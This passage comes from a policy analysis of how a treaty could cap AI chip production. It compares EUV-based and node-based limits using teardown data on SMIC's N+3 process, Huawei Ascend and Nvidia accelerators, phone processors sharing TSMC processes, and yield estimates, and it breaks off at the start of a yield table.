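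A cap on 7 nm-class production would have counted those wafers whoever the customer claimed to be, which is an advantage over rules that depend on knowing the buyer. When the first TSMC die became public, the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* called it impossible for Huawei to pass off such a complex design as an intermediary's.

### What a teardown found in N+3

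According to Epoch AI, Huawei moved to SMIC's N+3 process with the Ascend 950, which went into mass production in early 2026. Huawei also uses N+3 for the Kirin 9030, the processor in its Mate 80 phones. The best measurements of the process come from Ahmad and Wagner's June 2026 teardown of that chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

They cut thin slices through the chip's logic and memory, some across the fins and others across the gates, and examined them under a transmission electron microscope. Successive wiring layers run at right angles to each other, so each direction of cut shows only every second layer. They did the same with an N6 chip, the MediaTek Helio G99, for comparison.

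| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fin pitch | 30 to 32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Lowest wiring layer (M0) | 32.5 nm, SAQP | about 40 nm, SADP |
| Next layer (M1) | 38 nm, SADP | 57 nm |
| Next layer (M2) | 40 nm, SADP | about 40 nm, SADP |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Logic density | 113.4 MTr/mm² | 107.7 MTr/mm² |

The 32.5 nm wire pitch is finer than the 36 nm on Intel's newest processors, though Ahmad and Wagner warn against concluding much from one layer. They infer quadruple patterning from the wire widths, which alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm. SMIC would have had to print that layer at a pitch of about 130 nm and the fins at 128 nm. An immersion machine can print both easily, but the cuts and vias that follow are hard.

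SMIC has to align those cuts and vias with less accurate machines. According to heise online, the best ASML machine it is allowed to buy aligns one exposure with the next to within 1.6 nm, while the newest immersion machines achieve less than 1 nm. The same calculation that gave a cut a total margin of 10 nm at a 40 nm pitch gives about 8 nm at a 32.5 nm pitch.

N+3 is denser than N6 because of its layout. The gate pitch is the same on both processes, but N+3's standard cells, the small blocks of transistors from which designers assemble logic, are 5% shorter, which accounts for the whole difference. They are shorter partly because SMIC places the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, as Intel did at 10 nm. N6 puts the contact to one side, which takes more room.

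By the same measurements, SMIC has moved from about N7's density to slightly past N6's in one generation. Its previous process, N+2, has a cell height of 252 nm and a gate pitch of about 63 nm. Scaling by those two dimensions gives N+2 a density of roughly 93 MTr/mm², close to N7's 91.

SMIC's N+3 process has not reached 5 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) examined the same phone processor and found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. That agrees with Ahmad and Wagner's density measure, on which N+3 falls 18% short of TSMC's N5 (about 138 MTr/mm²). Both teams call N+3 a 7 nm-class process, so a node limit at 7 nm-class would cover it, but one at "5 nm and below" would not.

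A process affects speed and power efficiency as well as density. The Kirin 9030 performs like an Android flagship chip from three years earlier, and its efficiency is further behind. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner blame both the process and Huawei's core designs. Efficiency matters at least as much in a data centre, where the operator has to power and cool thousands of chips.

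### One process for phones and accelerators

SMIC has used the same advanced processes for Huawei's phone processors and AI accelerators since it began making either. Patel and colleagues list both the Kirin 9000S phone processor and the Ascend 910B accelerator as products of SMIC's 7 nm-class lines. CSET notes that these lines have so little capacity that Huawei has to choose between phone processors and accelerators. SMIC also uses its newer N+3 process for both the Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950.

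Neither EUV use nor process node separates Ascend accelerators from phone processors at SMIC. A limit based on EUV would restrict neither product, while a limit at 7 nm-class would restrict both, and millions of phones would count against a quota meant for AI. An inspector would have to tell the products apart by something else, such as die size, which is about 140 mm² for the phone processor and 400 mm² for each of the two dies in an Ascend 950.

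Watching only SMIC would also soon be insufficient. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group, at the government's direction. They expect other Chinese accelerator designers, including Alibaba and Cambricon, to benefit.

Even within SMIC, it is hard to tell which equipment makes which chips. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One building makes advanced chips and is under US sanctions, while the other is allowed to import equipment because it officially makes only older kinds. An inspector who counted machines building by building could easily attribute advanced wafers to the wrong tools.

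### What the Ascend 950 delivers

*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of Huawei's chairmen, describes the two versions of the 950 that the company sells. The 950PR is for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage in which a language model reads its prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer. Decode depends more on fast memory than prefill does. Both versions use the same logic die and reach 1,000 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers (FP8).

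The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, reaches 1,979 TFLOPS in FP8, about twice the arithmetic speed of Huawei's newest accelerator. The 950DT's memory bandwidth is similar to the H100's. The table converts each chip to H100-equivalents using Epoch AI's method, which relies on 16-bit arithmetic for the 910C because that chip has no native FP8.

| | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
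|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

By this measure the 950 is worse than the 910C. It contains about 800 mm² of logic, compared with 1,330 mm² in the 910C, probably because Huawei expected too many large dies to fail at SMIC. The 950 has advantages that this measure doesn't include. It can compute with 4-bit numbers at 2,000 TFLOPS, and it exchanges data with other chips 2.5 times as fast as the 910C.

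A 950 die becomes a training chip or a prefill chip only when Huawei packages it with one kind of memory or the other. One can therefore tell little about the final product from the wafer, and a rule applied in the fab would have to treat both versions alike.

Nvidia's current chips are much further ahead of Huawei's Ascend 950 than the H100 is. The B300 reaches 13,500 TFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, almost seven times the 950's figure, and has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth. The gap is smaller per dollar. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT, the B300 would provide about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar.

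Epoch AI expects the gap in arithmetic per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, and Huawei's own marketing implies nearly the same figure. Xu claimed that a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs would have 6.7 times the computing power of an upcoming Nvidia rack. That rack holds 72 Rubin chips, so each Rubin would have about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend 950DT.

Xu said that Huawei was building such large systems because mainland China would lag in process nodes for a relatively long time, and Huawei would make up for it by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 910Cs, has a higher peak speed than Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack but draws about 560 kilowatts, almost four times as much power.

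The Ascend 950 is now in commercial use. Huawei scheduled its cloud service for 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first 950DT cluster for customers outside China began operating in November, according to ServerNews's *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 as the launch date for the successor, the 960DT. Huawei plans to double the 950's computing power with the 960 series. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 series on the same N+3 process as the 950, so the gain would have to come mostly from using more silicon.

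### Training and serving models on Ascend

The chips' specifications are not enough to tell whether AI developers can do important work on them. Running a finished model, called inference, is easier than training one, and Ascend chips have been capable of it for some time. Xu says that Huawei's cloud service relied on the 910B and 910C in early 2025 to keep up with demand for DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's research reportedly found that the 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's inference performance.

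Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks without a failure that ruins the run. In the best-known attempt, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how immature Huawei's software is, which suggests that the process node was not the main obstacle.

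Results improved during 2026. In June a team that included Huawei staff finished post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. Post-training adjusts a model that has already been pretrained on a huge body of text, and needs far less computation than pretraining. The team adjusted every parameter and used more than 30% of the chips' theoretical speed, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026). The cluster had 1,000 910Cs, according to Luke James in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026). Feng, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026), still described Chinese chipmakers as successful at inference but struggling with training.

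Pretraining on domestic chips came later. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found that a growing number of Chinese laboratories were moving earlier stages of training to them. In November the state carrier China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model pretrained on 8,192 910Cs. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) calls it the largest open-weight model trained entirely on Chinese hardware and software. Only about 17 billion of its parameters are active at a time, which reduces the computation needed. The researchers also redesigned the model to suit the 910C (Radar Digital, *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips*, 2026).

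Those 8,192 chips have a combined theoretical peak of about 6.4 million TFLOPS. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI is estimated to have used for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, had about 7.8 million. China Telecom's cluster was therefore in the same range, though well short of what leading developers use now.

It is doubtful that the hardware is "entirely Chinese", given how many 910C dies TSMC made. The 950DT will be a clearer test of SMIC's process. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. After the R2 failure, such a commitment would be strong evidence of DeepSeek's confidence in the chips, but DeepSeek has not yet trained V5 on them.

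Supply remains a problem even for developers who can use Ascend well. In *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chi and Xu (2026) describe how Huawei adapted popular inference software to run models from the developer MiniMax. At the event they cover, MiniMax's founder rated his company's new model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it.

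### How much an EUV-based limit would miss

The Ascend 950 meets any reasonable definition of an AI accelerator, and SMIC makes it without EUV. An EUV-based limit would therefore fail the coverage test if it has to cover all data-centre accelerators. Defenders of the limit can reply that it only needs to cover the ones that matter. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and Huawei's total output for 2026 to provide less than 4% of the computing capacity of Nvidia's. A treaty meant to slow the most advanced AI development might tolerate a gap of that size.

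Weak accelerators can be combined into a powerful system, which weakens this reply. Needing a large quantity is a serious handicap for a bomb made from uranium enriched to just below the 20% line, but much less of one for a data centre, which can be as large as its owner can afford to build and power. The 8,192-chip system that Huawei designed around the 950DT has the arithmetic speed of about 4,100 H100s. Some of that speed is lost in practice because Huawei cannot give every chip in such a large system a fast connection to every other, but developers can recover part of the loss by arranging the work so that chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours.

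Huawei's current weakness is also an unreliable guide to what would happen under a treaty, because only part of it comes from lacking EUV. Export controls have left the company short of high-bandwidth memory, its software is less mature than Nvidia's, and low yields at SMIC have led it to use small dies. If a treaty capped only production that uses EUV, TSMC could make DUV accelerators for any customer, with better yields, Korean memory and Nvidia's designs and software. It would have a strong reason to do so, since the cap would leave some buyers unable to get the best chips. Huawei's output is therefore closer to a minimum for what uncapped DUV production could deliver. The 910C, which has larger dies, many of them made by TSMC, already outperforms the SMIC-made 950 by more than half in H100-equivalents.

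## Nvidia accelerators and phone processors made on the same TSMC processes

SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors and accelerators on the same process because it has so little advanced capacity. TSMC has far more capacity and many more customers, but it also makes both kinds of chip on the same processes. Phone companies started using each TSMC process family up to N3, the 3 nm generation, well before Nvidia did.

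### Which chips use which process

The table gives the year each product first shipped or is due to ship. TSMC calls its two newest processes A16 and A14. These processes are unrelated to the Apple phone processors of the same names.

| TSMC process family | Nvidia data-centre chip | Phone processors | Other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | A100 (2020) | Apple A12 (2018), Qualcomm Snapdragon 855 (2019) | AMD desktop and server processors (2019), PlayStation 5 (2020) |
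| N5 and N4 | H100 (2022), Blackwell B200 (2024) | Apple A14 (2020), MediaTek Dimensity 9000 (2022) | Apple M1 laptop chip (2020), Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming chip (2022) |
| N3 | Rubin (2026) | Apple A17 Pro (2023), Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite (2024) | Apple M3 (2023), Intel Lunar Lake laptop chip (2024), Google TPU v7 (2025) |
| N2 | None | Apple and other phone makers (2026) | AMD server processor and accelerator (2026) |
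| A16 | Feynman (2028) | None announced | None announced |

N7 had many uses before Nvidia made any accelerator on it. By the end of 2018 TSMC had received more than 40 finished N7 designs, for phones, game consoles, AI, general-purpose processors, graphics and networking. According to TSMC's *Excellent power, performance and area benefit, proven process maturity*, N7 provided 22% of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2019, more than a year before the A100. A cap on 7 nm-class production at that time would have restricted more than a fifth of TSMC's business without affecting any of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

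### Why phones came first

Phone processors reached N7 about 20 months before Nvidia's accelerators, N5 two years before and N3 three years before. Apple was usually first. MacRumors' *Rise of AI Is Corroding Apple's Influence Over TSMC* (2026) reports that for much of the past decade Apple took more than half of the initial output at each new node, and sometimes nearly all of it. Apple's orders helped TSMC pay for new factories when no other customer could buy on that scale.

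Phone companies could also afford to design chips for these processes. In 2018 AnandTech cited estimates of about $150 million to develop an average system chip at 7 nm and $200 to $250 million at 5 nm. Spread over 100 million phones, $250 million is $2.50 per phone.

Small dies also have an advantage on a new process, when defects are most common, because each die is less likely to contain one. In a simple model, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about 66% of 140 mm² phone dies would have no defects, but only 9% of dies the size of an H100. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the shares rise to 87% and 44%.

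Nvidia can sell many of the imperfect dies by switching off the faulty parts. The H100 die has 144 processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, but Nvidia enables only 132 of them in the fastest version (NVIDIA, 2022). This makes large dies affordable on a mature process, but on a process with very many defects, most dies would still be unsellable.

TSMC's A16 process is an exception. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) relayed reports that Nvidia was the only A16 customer and that Apple had not yet begun discussions about using the process. TrendForce notes that Nvidia had usually preferred more mature processes until then. Apple had been the first to use each new TSMC node for over a decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tipped to be TSMC's first A16 customer, ahead of Apple*.

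Nvidia is cautious about adopting new processes, so its chips lag further behind phones than accelerators in general do. Huawei's first Ascend 910 reached TSMC's 7 nm generation before Nvidia's A100 did, and Google and AMD had accelerators on N3 a year before Nvidia's Rubin. AMD has been preparing a processor and an accelerator on N2 in the same period as Apple's first N2 phone chips. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel calls this a big risk that AMD took to try to get ahead of Nvidia.

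### Nvidia's custom process names

Since the H100, Nvidia has used separately named versions of TSMC's processes. It calls the H100's process 4N and describes it as customised for Nvidia. The name is easy to confuse with N4, a standard process that TSMC also sells.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA "Blackwell" GeForce RTX to Feature Same 5nm-based TSMC 4N Foundry Node* (2024) explains that TSMC considers 4N a derivative of its 5 nm EUV process, despite the "4". Little is public about how much 4N improves on N5. TSMC's standard N4P, from the same family, is 6% denser and 22% more power-efficient than N5. The differences within the family are therefore small compared with the 84% density gain from N7 to N5.

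The Blackwell B200 uses a later custom version, 4NP, which TechInsights' *TSMC 4NP Process Technology (NVIDIA variant) Process Analysis* (2025) examines. For Rubin, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) uses both "3NP" and "N3P", the name of a standard TSMC process, so the custom 3NP is probably close to the standard N3P.

A treaty that listed capped processes by name would have to include such custom variants, but a density threshold would cover them without naming them.

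Nvidia uses even its custom 4N process for both accelerators and gaming chips. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Tensor Core GPU TSMC Custom NVIDIA 4N FinFET Process* identifies 4N as the process of the H100, and TechInsights' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 GPU TSMC 4N FinFET Custom Process* identifies it as the process of a gaming graphics card. A cap on 4N alone would not affect any phones, but it would restrict gaming chips as well as accelerators.

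### The A100, a frontier accelerator made without EUV

The A100 is the clearest example of a leading accelerator that an EUV-based limit would not have covered. NVIDIA (2020) lists the chip's process as TSMC's N7, which uses only DUV machines. TSMC already had a 7 nm process with EUV layers, N7+, but Nvidia did not use it for the A100.

TSMC made Nvidia's A100 without EUV, yet the die measures 826 mm² and contains 54.2 billion transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* notes that Nvidia could hardly have made it larger, because a lithography machine can expose only about 850 mm² at a time. TSMC could thus make dies of nearly the maximum size, in commercial volumes, with multipatterning.

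Developers trained some of the most important models of 2022 and 2023 on A100s. Meta reported using 992 of them to train OPT-175B, its 2022 counterpart to GPT-3, and 2,048 to train the largest of its first LLaMA models, released in February 2023. That LLaMA model took about three weeks to train and was competitive with much larger models from Google. Meta also used A100s for Llama 2 later that year.

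OpenAI has not disclosed the hardware used to train GPT-4, so the figure of 25,000 A100s cited by IAPS is an estimate. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Nvidia's partners planned to ship their first H100 systems that October, so the A100 was the best Nvidia chip OpenAI could have had in quantity, which supports the estimate. Not every frontier model was trained on A100s, since Google trained PaLM, its main model of 2022, on its own TPUs.

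An EUV-based cap in those years would have let Nvidia sell as many A100s as TSMC could make, while a cap on 7 nm-class production would have counted all of them.

The case for an EUV-based limit has become stronger since then. Nvidia's H100, Blackwell and Rubin are all made with EUV, as are the current accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD. The H100 performs 16-bit matrix arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as the A100. An EUV-based limit would cover the best accelerators now on sale, and the main exceptions are Chinese.

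However, a cap would give Nvidia a reason to return to N7 with a newer design, and the A100's success shows that large accelerators on N7 are practical. The loss in performance would depend on how much of the progress since 2020 came from the process rather than the design.

Even a chip no better than the A100 could matter in large enough numbers. At 16-bit precision, 25,000 A100s have the same peak speed as about 7,800 H100s.

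### The contest for N3 wafers

TSMC started selling N3 chips in 2023, and at first nearly all of them went into phones and personal computers. Apple still used the vast majority in 2025, according to Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD then moved their main accelerators to N3 within about a year of each other, and TSMC could not expand fast enough to supply everyone.

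TSMC does not publish how many wafers it makes for each type of product, so the best available figures come from SemiAnalysis's model. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI-related chips will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Most of the rest goes to phones and to processors for ordinary computers.

Both percentages overstate the share of accelerators, because "AI-related" includes the general-purpose processors and network chips in AI data centres. Nvidia's Rubin racks, for example, also contain its Vera processor and NVLink switch, both made on N3. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC also uses N3 for the base dies of high-bandwidth memory, the layer of logic at the bottom of each stack. A treaty that caps accelerators would have to specify whether such supporting chips count towards the cap.

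Phones still use a lot of N3 wafers, 437,000 in 2026 by Chiam and colleagues' estimate. Phones and ordinary processors together take only a little over 40% of N3 wafers, so TSMC's total N3 output must be more than a million wafers for the year. A 300 mm wafer fits about 450 dies of 140 mm², so the phone wafers could supply nearly 200 million processors, before subtracting defective dies.

TSMC has given AI customers priority over consumer electronics makers. Accelerators have larger dies and more complex packaging, so TSMC can charge more for them, and they have driven most of its recent growth. Demand from phone makers is also weakening, because the memory shortage has made phones more expensive. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of the phone wafers to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, if there were enough memory and packaging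 for them.

Many phone makers are also leaving N3 for N2. TSMC began mass production of N2 in late 2025, at 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month, and TrendForce cites a forecast of nearly 100,000 by the end of 2026. Patel expects Apple to take most N2 output in 2026 and closer to half in 2027, with its share falling steeply after that. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple's share of TSMC's leading process will fall from nearly 100% at N3 to under 50% at N2.

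TSMC has reasons to avoid depending entirely on accelerators. Patel says TSMC is more willing to give capacity to Amazon's Graviton, a general-purpose server processor, than to Amazon's Trainium accelerator, because it expects steadier growth from ordinary processors. TSMC is also building more N3 capacity in Taiwan and Arizona, although it usually stops expanding a node once the node reaches its planned size.

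### Whether a node could belong mostly to accelerators

If the forecast for 2027 is right, N3 will be mostly an AI node within four years of its first phone chip. A cap on N3 would then target AI chips much more selectively than it would have in 2024, but it would still restrict many other products. Even if N3 output stayed at a million wafers, the 14% left for other products would be 140,000 wafers, enough for about 60 million phone processors.

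A bigger problem is that a cap on N3 alone would miss Nvidia's best-selling accelerators. Nvidia will still ship more Blackwell than Rubin chips in 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues, and TSMC makes Blackwell on its older 5 nm family of processes. Extending the cap to that family would also restrict the phone, laptop and gaming chips made on it.

N2, the generation after N3, serves mainly phones in 2026. A limit on "N3 or denser" would include it, while a limit on N3 alone would encourage accelerator designers to move to N2, the better process. Capping a single generation in the middle of the range therefore makes little sense, however many of its wafers go to AI.

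TSMC's A16 process comes close to separating AI accelerators from phone processors, because at present only AI customers want it. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report on TSMC's latest roadmap, describes A16 as a version of N2P, a standard 2 nm process, with the power wiring moved to the back of the wafer. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front, but it requires extra design work and mainly benefits large chips that use a lot of power. TSMC plans to begin volume production around the end of 2026, and the first products should follow about a year later.

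A cap on A16 production would not affect phones, but it would cover very few accelerators. It would exclude Rubin, Blackwell, every TPU so far and the Ascend series. Nvidia could also avoid the cap by making Feynman on N2P. By TSMC's figures, this would mean giving up at most a 10% gain in speed or a 20% saving in power, a small sacrifice to avoid a production limit.

Nvidia may make only part of Feynman on A16. Malik (2026), in *Nvidia Hits A Snag?*, relays a Taiwanese report that Nvidia could not get enough A16 capacity and would use the process only for the most critical parts. The report is weak evidence, but the approach is plausible because other accelerators already combine dies made on different processes.

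A16 is associated with AI, but the next generation may not be. TSMC's next major process, A14, is due to enter production in 2028, and *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports strong interest from both AI and smartphone customers. For 2029, TSMC plans A12, a version of A14 with power wiring on the back of the chip, for AI and high-performance computing.

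These plans suggest that TSMC will keep offering a version without backside power for phones and another with it for data centres. Like density, though, backside power is not a reliable marker of an AI accelerator, because Intel already uses it in laptop processors made on its 18A process and all of Nvidia's accelerators so far have worked without it.

### What sets an accelerator apart from a phone chip

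Accelerators and phone processors contain similar transistors and wires. They differ in how much silicon they use, how their circuits are arranged and what surrounds the die in the package. The table compares a typical flagship phone processor with the two Nvidia chips made on the 4N process.

| | Flagship phone processor | RTX 4090 gaming chip | H100 accelerator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Die area | About 140 mm² | 608 mm² | 814 mm² |
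| Matrix units | A small neural engine | 512 Tensor Cores | 528 Tensor Cores |
| Type of memory | Low-power DRAM | Graphics DRAM | HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | Under 0.1 TB/s | 1 TB/s | About 3 TB/s |
| Silicon interposer | No | No | Yes |

Die area is the most obvious difference. Accelerator designers want as much arithmetic as possible on one piece of silicon, because data moves much faster within a die than between dies. According to Patel, the largest area a machine can expose at once is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², and Nvidia's dies have stayed close to this limit on every process. To get more silicon than the limit allows, Nvidia joins two dies in one package. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each of Rubin's two dies at around 800 mm², and NVIDIA says the pair has 336 billion transistors in total.

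A phone processor has to be cheap and run on a small battery, so designers keep it small. A wafer that holds about 450 phone processors holds only about 63 H100s.

However, an accelerator does not need a large die. AMD's MI300X, which competes with the H100, divides its arithmetic among eight compute dies of about 115 mm² each. A rule that restricted only large dies would cover the H100 but exempt AMD's compute dies along with phone chips, unless it counted the total silicon area in the finished package.

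Matrix units are circuits that multiply and add whole blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia calls its version Tensor Cores. Each of the A100's 432 Tensor Cores can do 256 multiplications and as many additions of 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. At 1.41 GHz, that gives the chip a peak of 312 TFLOPS, compared with 78 TFLOPS without the Tensor Cores.

Phone processors also have matrix units, for tasks such as recognising speech and improving photographs. Apple rates the one in the A17 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second, while the H100 reaches about 2,000 trillion with 8-bit integers. The speed of the matrix units, rather than their presence, therefore separates data-centre chips from phone processors.

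Gaming chips are harder to separate from AI accelerators. The RTX 4090 has nearly as many Tensor Cores as the H100 and three-quarters of its die area. But the H100 is specialised in other ways. NVIDIA notes that only two of the H100's 66 active processing clusters can draw graphics.

The clearest differences between these two chips are in memory and packaging. The H100 exchanges data with its five stacks of HBM over 5,120 data lines, compared with 64 in a typical phone. An ordinary circuit board cannot fit so many connections in such a small space. TSMC therefore mounts the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with fine wiring, in a process called CoWoS. The RTX 4090's memory chips sit on the circuit board instead.

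HBM has become more important with each generation of accelerator. The A100 launched with 40 GB of HBM and about 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Rubin has 288 GB and 22 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. No phone comes near these figures. HBM is also an imperfect marker of an accelerator, since AMD's Radeon VII, a gaming card sold in 2019, had HBM and used TSMC's 7 nm process.

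None of these features depends on the process node. The designer sets the die area and matrix units in the photomasks, and a fab can print either kind of chip with the same machines and process steps. The interposer and HBM are added after the wafer is finished, and other companies can do that work. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor for some accelerators, and that some TPUs and Trainium chips use an alternative packaging method from Intel.

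Most of the silicon in an AI data centre is memory. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from the 5 nm family and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, including HBM. Memory companies make the DRAM on their own processes, which have separate node names. A cap defined by TSMC's nodes would count only about a quarter of those wafers.

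## How much accelerator output depends on the node and on EUV

An EUV-based limit could tolerate some uncapped accelerators if they added little to the world's computing power. How much they can add depends on four factors:

computing capacity per year = wafers per year × dies per wafer × yield × computing power per die

A wafer holds about 63 H100 dies. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 44% of them have no defects, so 1,000 wafers yield about 28,000 perfect dies, plus many imperfect ones that Nvidia can still sell.

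A fab without EUV may make dies with less computing power, because its transistors take up more room. Its yield may also be lower, because its wafers go through more steps. It can compensate by processing more wafers if it has enough machines. The number of dies per wafer depends on die size, which the designer chooses.

### Computing power before and after EUV

Three generations of Nvidia accelerators span the introduction of EUV. TSMC made the V100 on a 12 nm process and the A100 on N7, both with DUV alone, and the H100 on 4N, which uses EUV. All three dies are close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, so die area hardly affects the comparison. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, excluding the doubling Nvidia advertises for matrices in which half the entries are zero.

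| | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EUV | No | No | Yes |
| Die area | 815 mm² | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Transistors | 21.1 billion | 54.2 billion | 80 billion |
| Transistor density (MTr/mm²) | 26 | 66 | 98 |
| 16-bit TFLOPS | 125 | 312 | 989 |
| TFLOPS per mm² | 0.15 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| TFLOPS per billion transistors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Power | 300 W | 400 W | 700 W |

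Transistor density rose by a factor of 2.5 from the V100 to the A100, but only by a factor of 1.5 from the A100 to the H100, the step that introduced EUV. Computing power per square millimetre rose faster at the EUV step, by a factor of 3.2 compared with 2.5, but most of that increase came from more arithmetic per transistor.

Part of this comes from clock speed, which rose from 1.41 to 1.83 GHz, a factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of about 1.65 comes from design. Each H100 Tensor Core, for instance, does twice as many 16-bit operations per clock cycle as an A100 Tensor Core. Nvidia also let the H100 draw 75% more power, so the new process is not solely responsible for the faster clock. Arithmetic per watt improved by nearly the same factor at both steps, 1.9 without EUV and 1.8 with it.

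If the new process accounts for all of the extra density and clock speed, it contributes a factor of about 1.9 to the total factor of 3.2. This is an upper estimate of EUV's contribution, because a new process also brings improvements besides EUV.

If Nvidia had built the H100 on N7 at the A100's density, its 80 billion transistors would have taken up about 1,220 mm². That is too much for one die, so Nvidia would have had to split the chip in two. TSMC advertised N5 as using 30% less power than N7 at the same speed, which suggests that the N7 version would have drawn about 1,000 watts instead of 700. By this rough estimate, without EUV the H100 would have needed about 50% more silicon and 40% more power, a serious but not prohibitive commercial disadvantage.

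Huawei's chips support this estimate. Excluding its vector units, the Ascend 910B reaches about 0.53 TFLOPS per square millimetre, 40% more than the A100, on a DUV process of the same class. Designers can therefore apply some of the progress made since 2020 to 7 nm chips. The newer Ascend 950 has about half the H100's computing power from nearly the same area of silicon. SMIC's N+3 process is 18% less dense than TSMC's N5, so density explains a factor of 1.2 in that gap, and design, clock speed and power explain the remaining factor of about 1.6.

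EUV makes a bigger difference to the newest chips. Epoch AI puts the density of TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin, at 224 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice that of N+3.

### How low a node line would have to reach

The V100 is older and weaker than any accelerator discussed so far, but OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-3 on 10,000 of them. A cap at the 7 nm class would not have covered the V100.

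The first chip from Groq, an American company that designs chips for running trained models, is a more surprising case. GlobalFoundries made it on a 14 nm process. According to Groq's published specifications, its 725 mm² die performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The A100 performs 624 trillion, even though its die is larger and its process is a full generation ahead.

Groq achieved this by leaving out external memory. The chip stores everything in 230 MB of fast memory on the die, so its arithmetic units rarely wait for data. But just holding a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes more than 300 chips. The design can work well for answering users quickly, but it is poorly suited to training large models because training needs several times as much memory.

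A node cutoff that covered both chips would have to include 14 nm and 12 nm processes, so it would apply to GlobalFoundries and to a much larger share of ordinary chip production.

Stopping at 7 nm-class is easier to justify by how much output is lost at older nodes. Matching one H100 at 16-bit precision takes about eight 12 nm V100s, which together draw 3.4 times as much power. Falling back to 12 nm therefore carries a far larger penalty than doing without EUV at 7 nm. Groq's design reduces the penalty of using an older node, reaching 0.26 TFLOPS per square millimetre at 16-bit precision against the V100's 0.15, but only for a narrower range of work.

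### Yield and the size of the die

The yield formula used earlier for Nvidia's dies, e^(−A × D), also applies to Huawei's. SMIC does not publish its defect density D, so the table uses three possible values to estimate yields for dies the size of Huawei's phone processor, the Ascend 950 die and the 910C die.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield at 0.1 defects/cm² | Yield at 0.2 | Yield at 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
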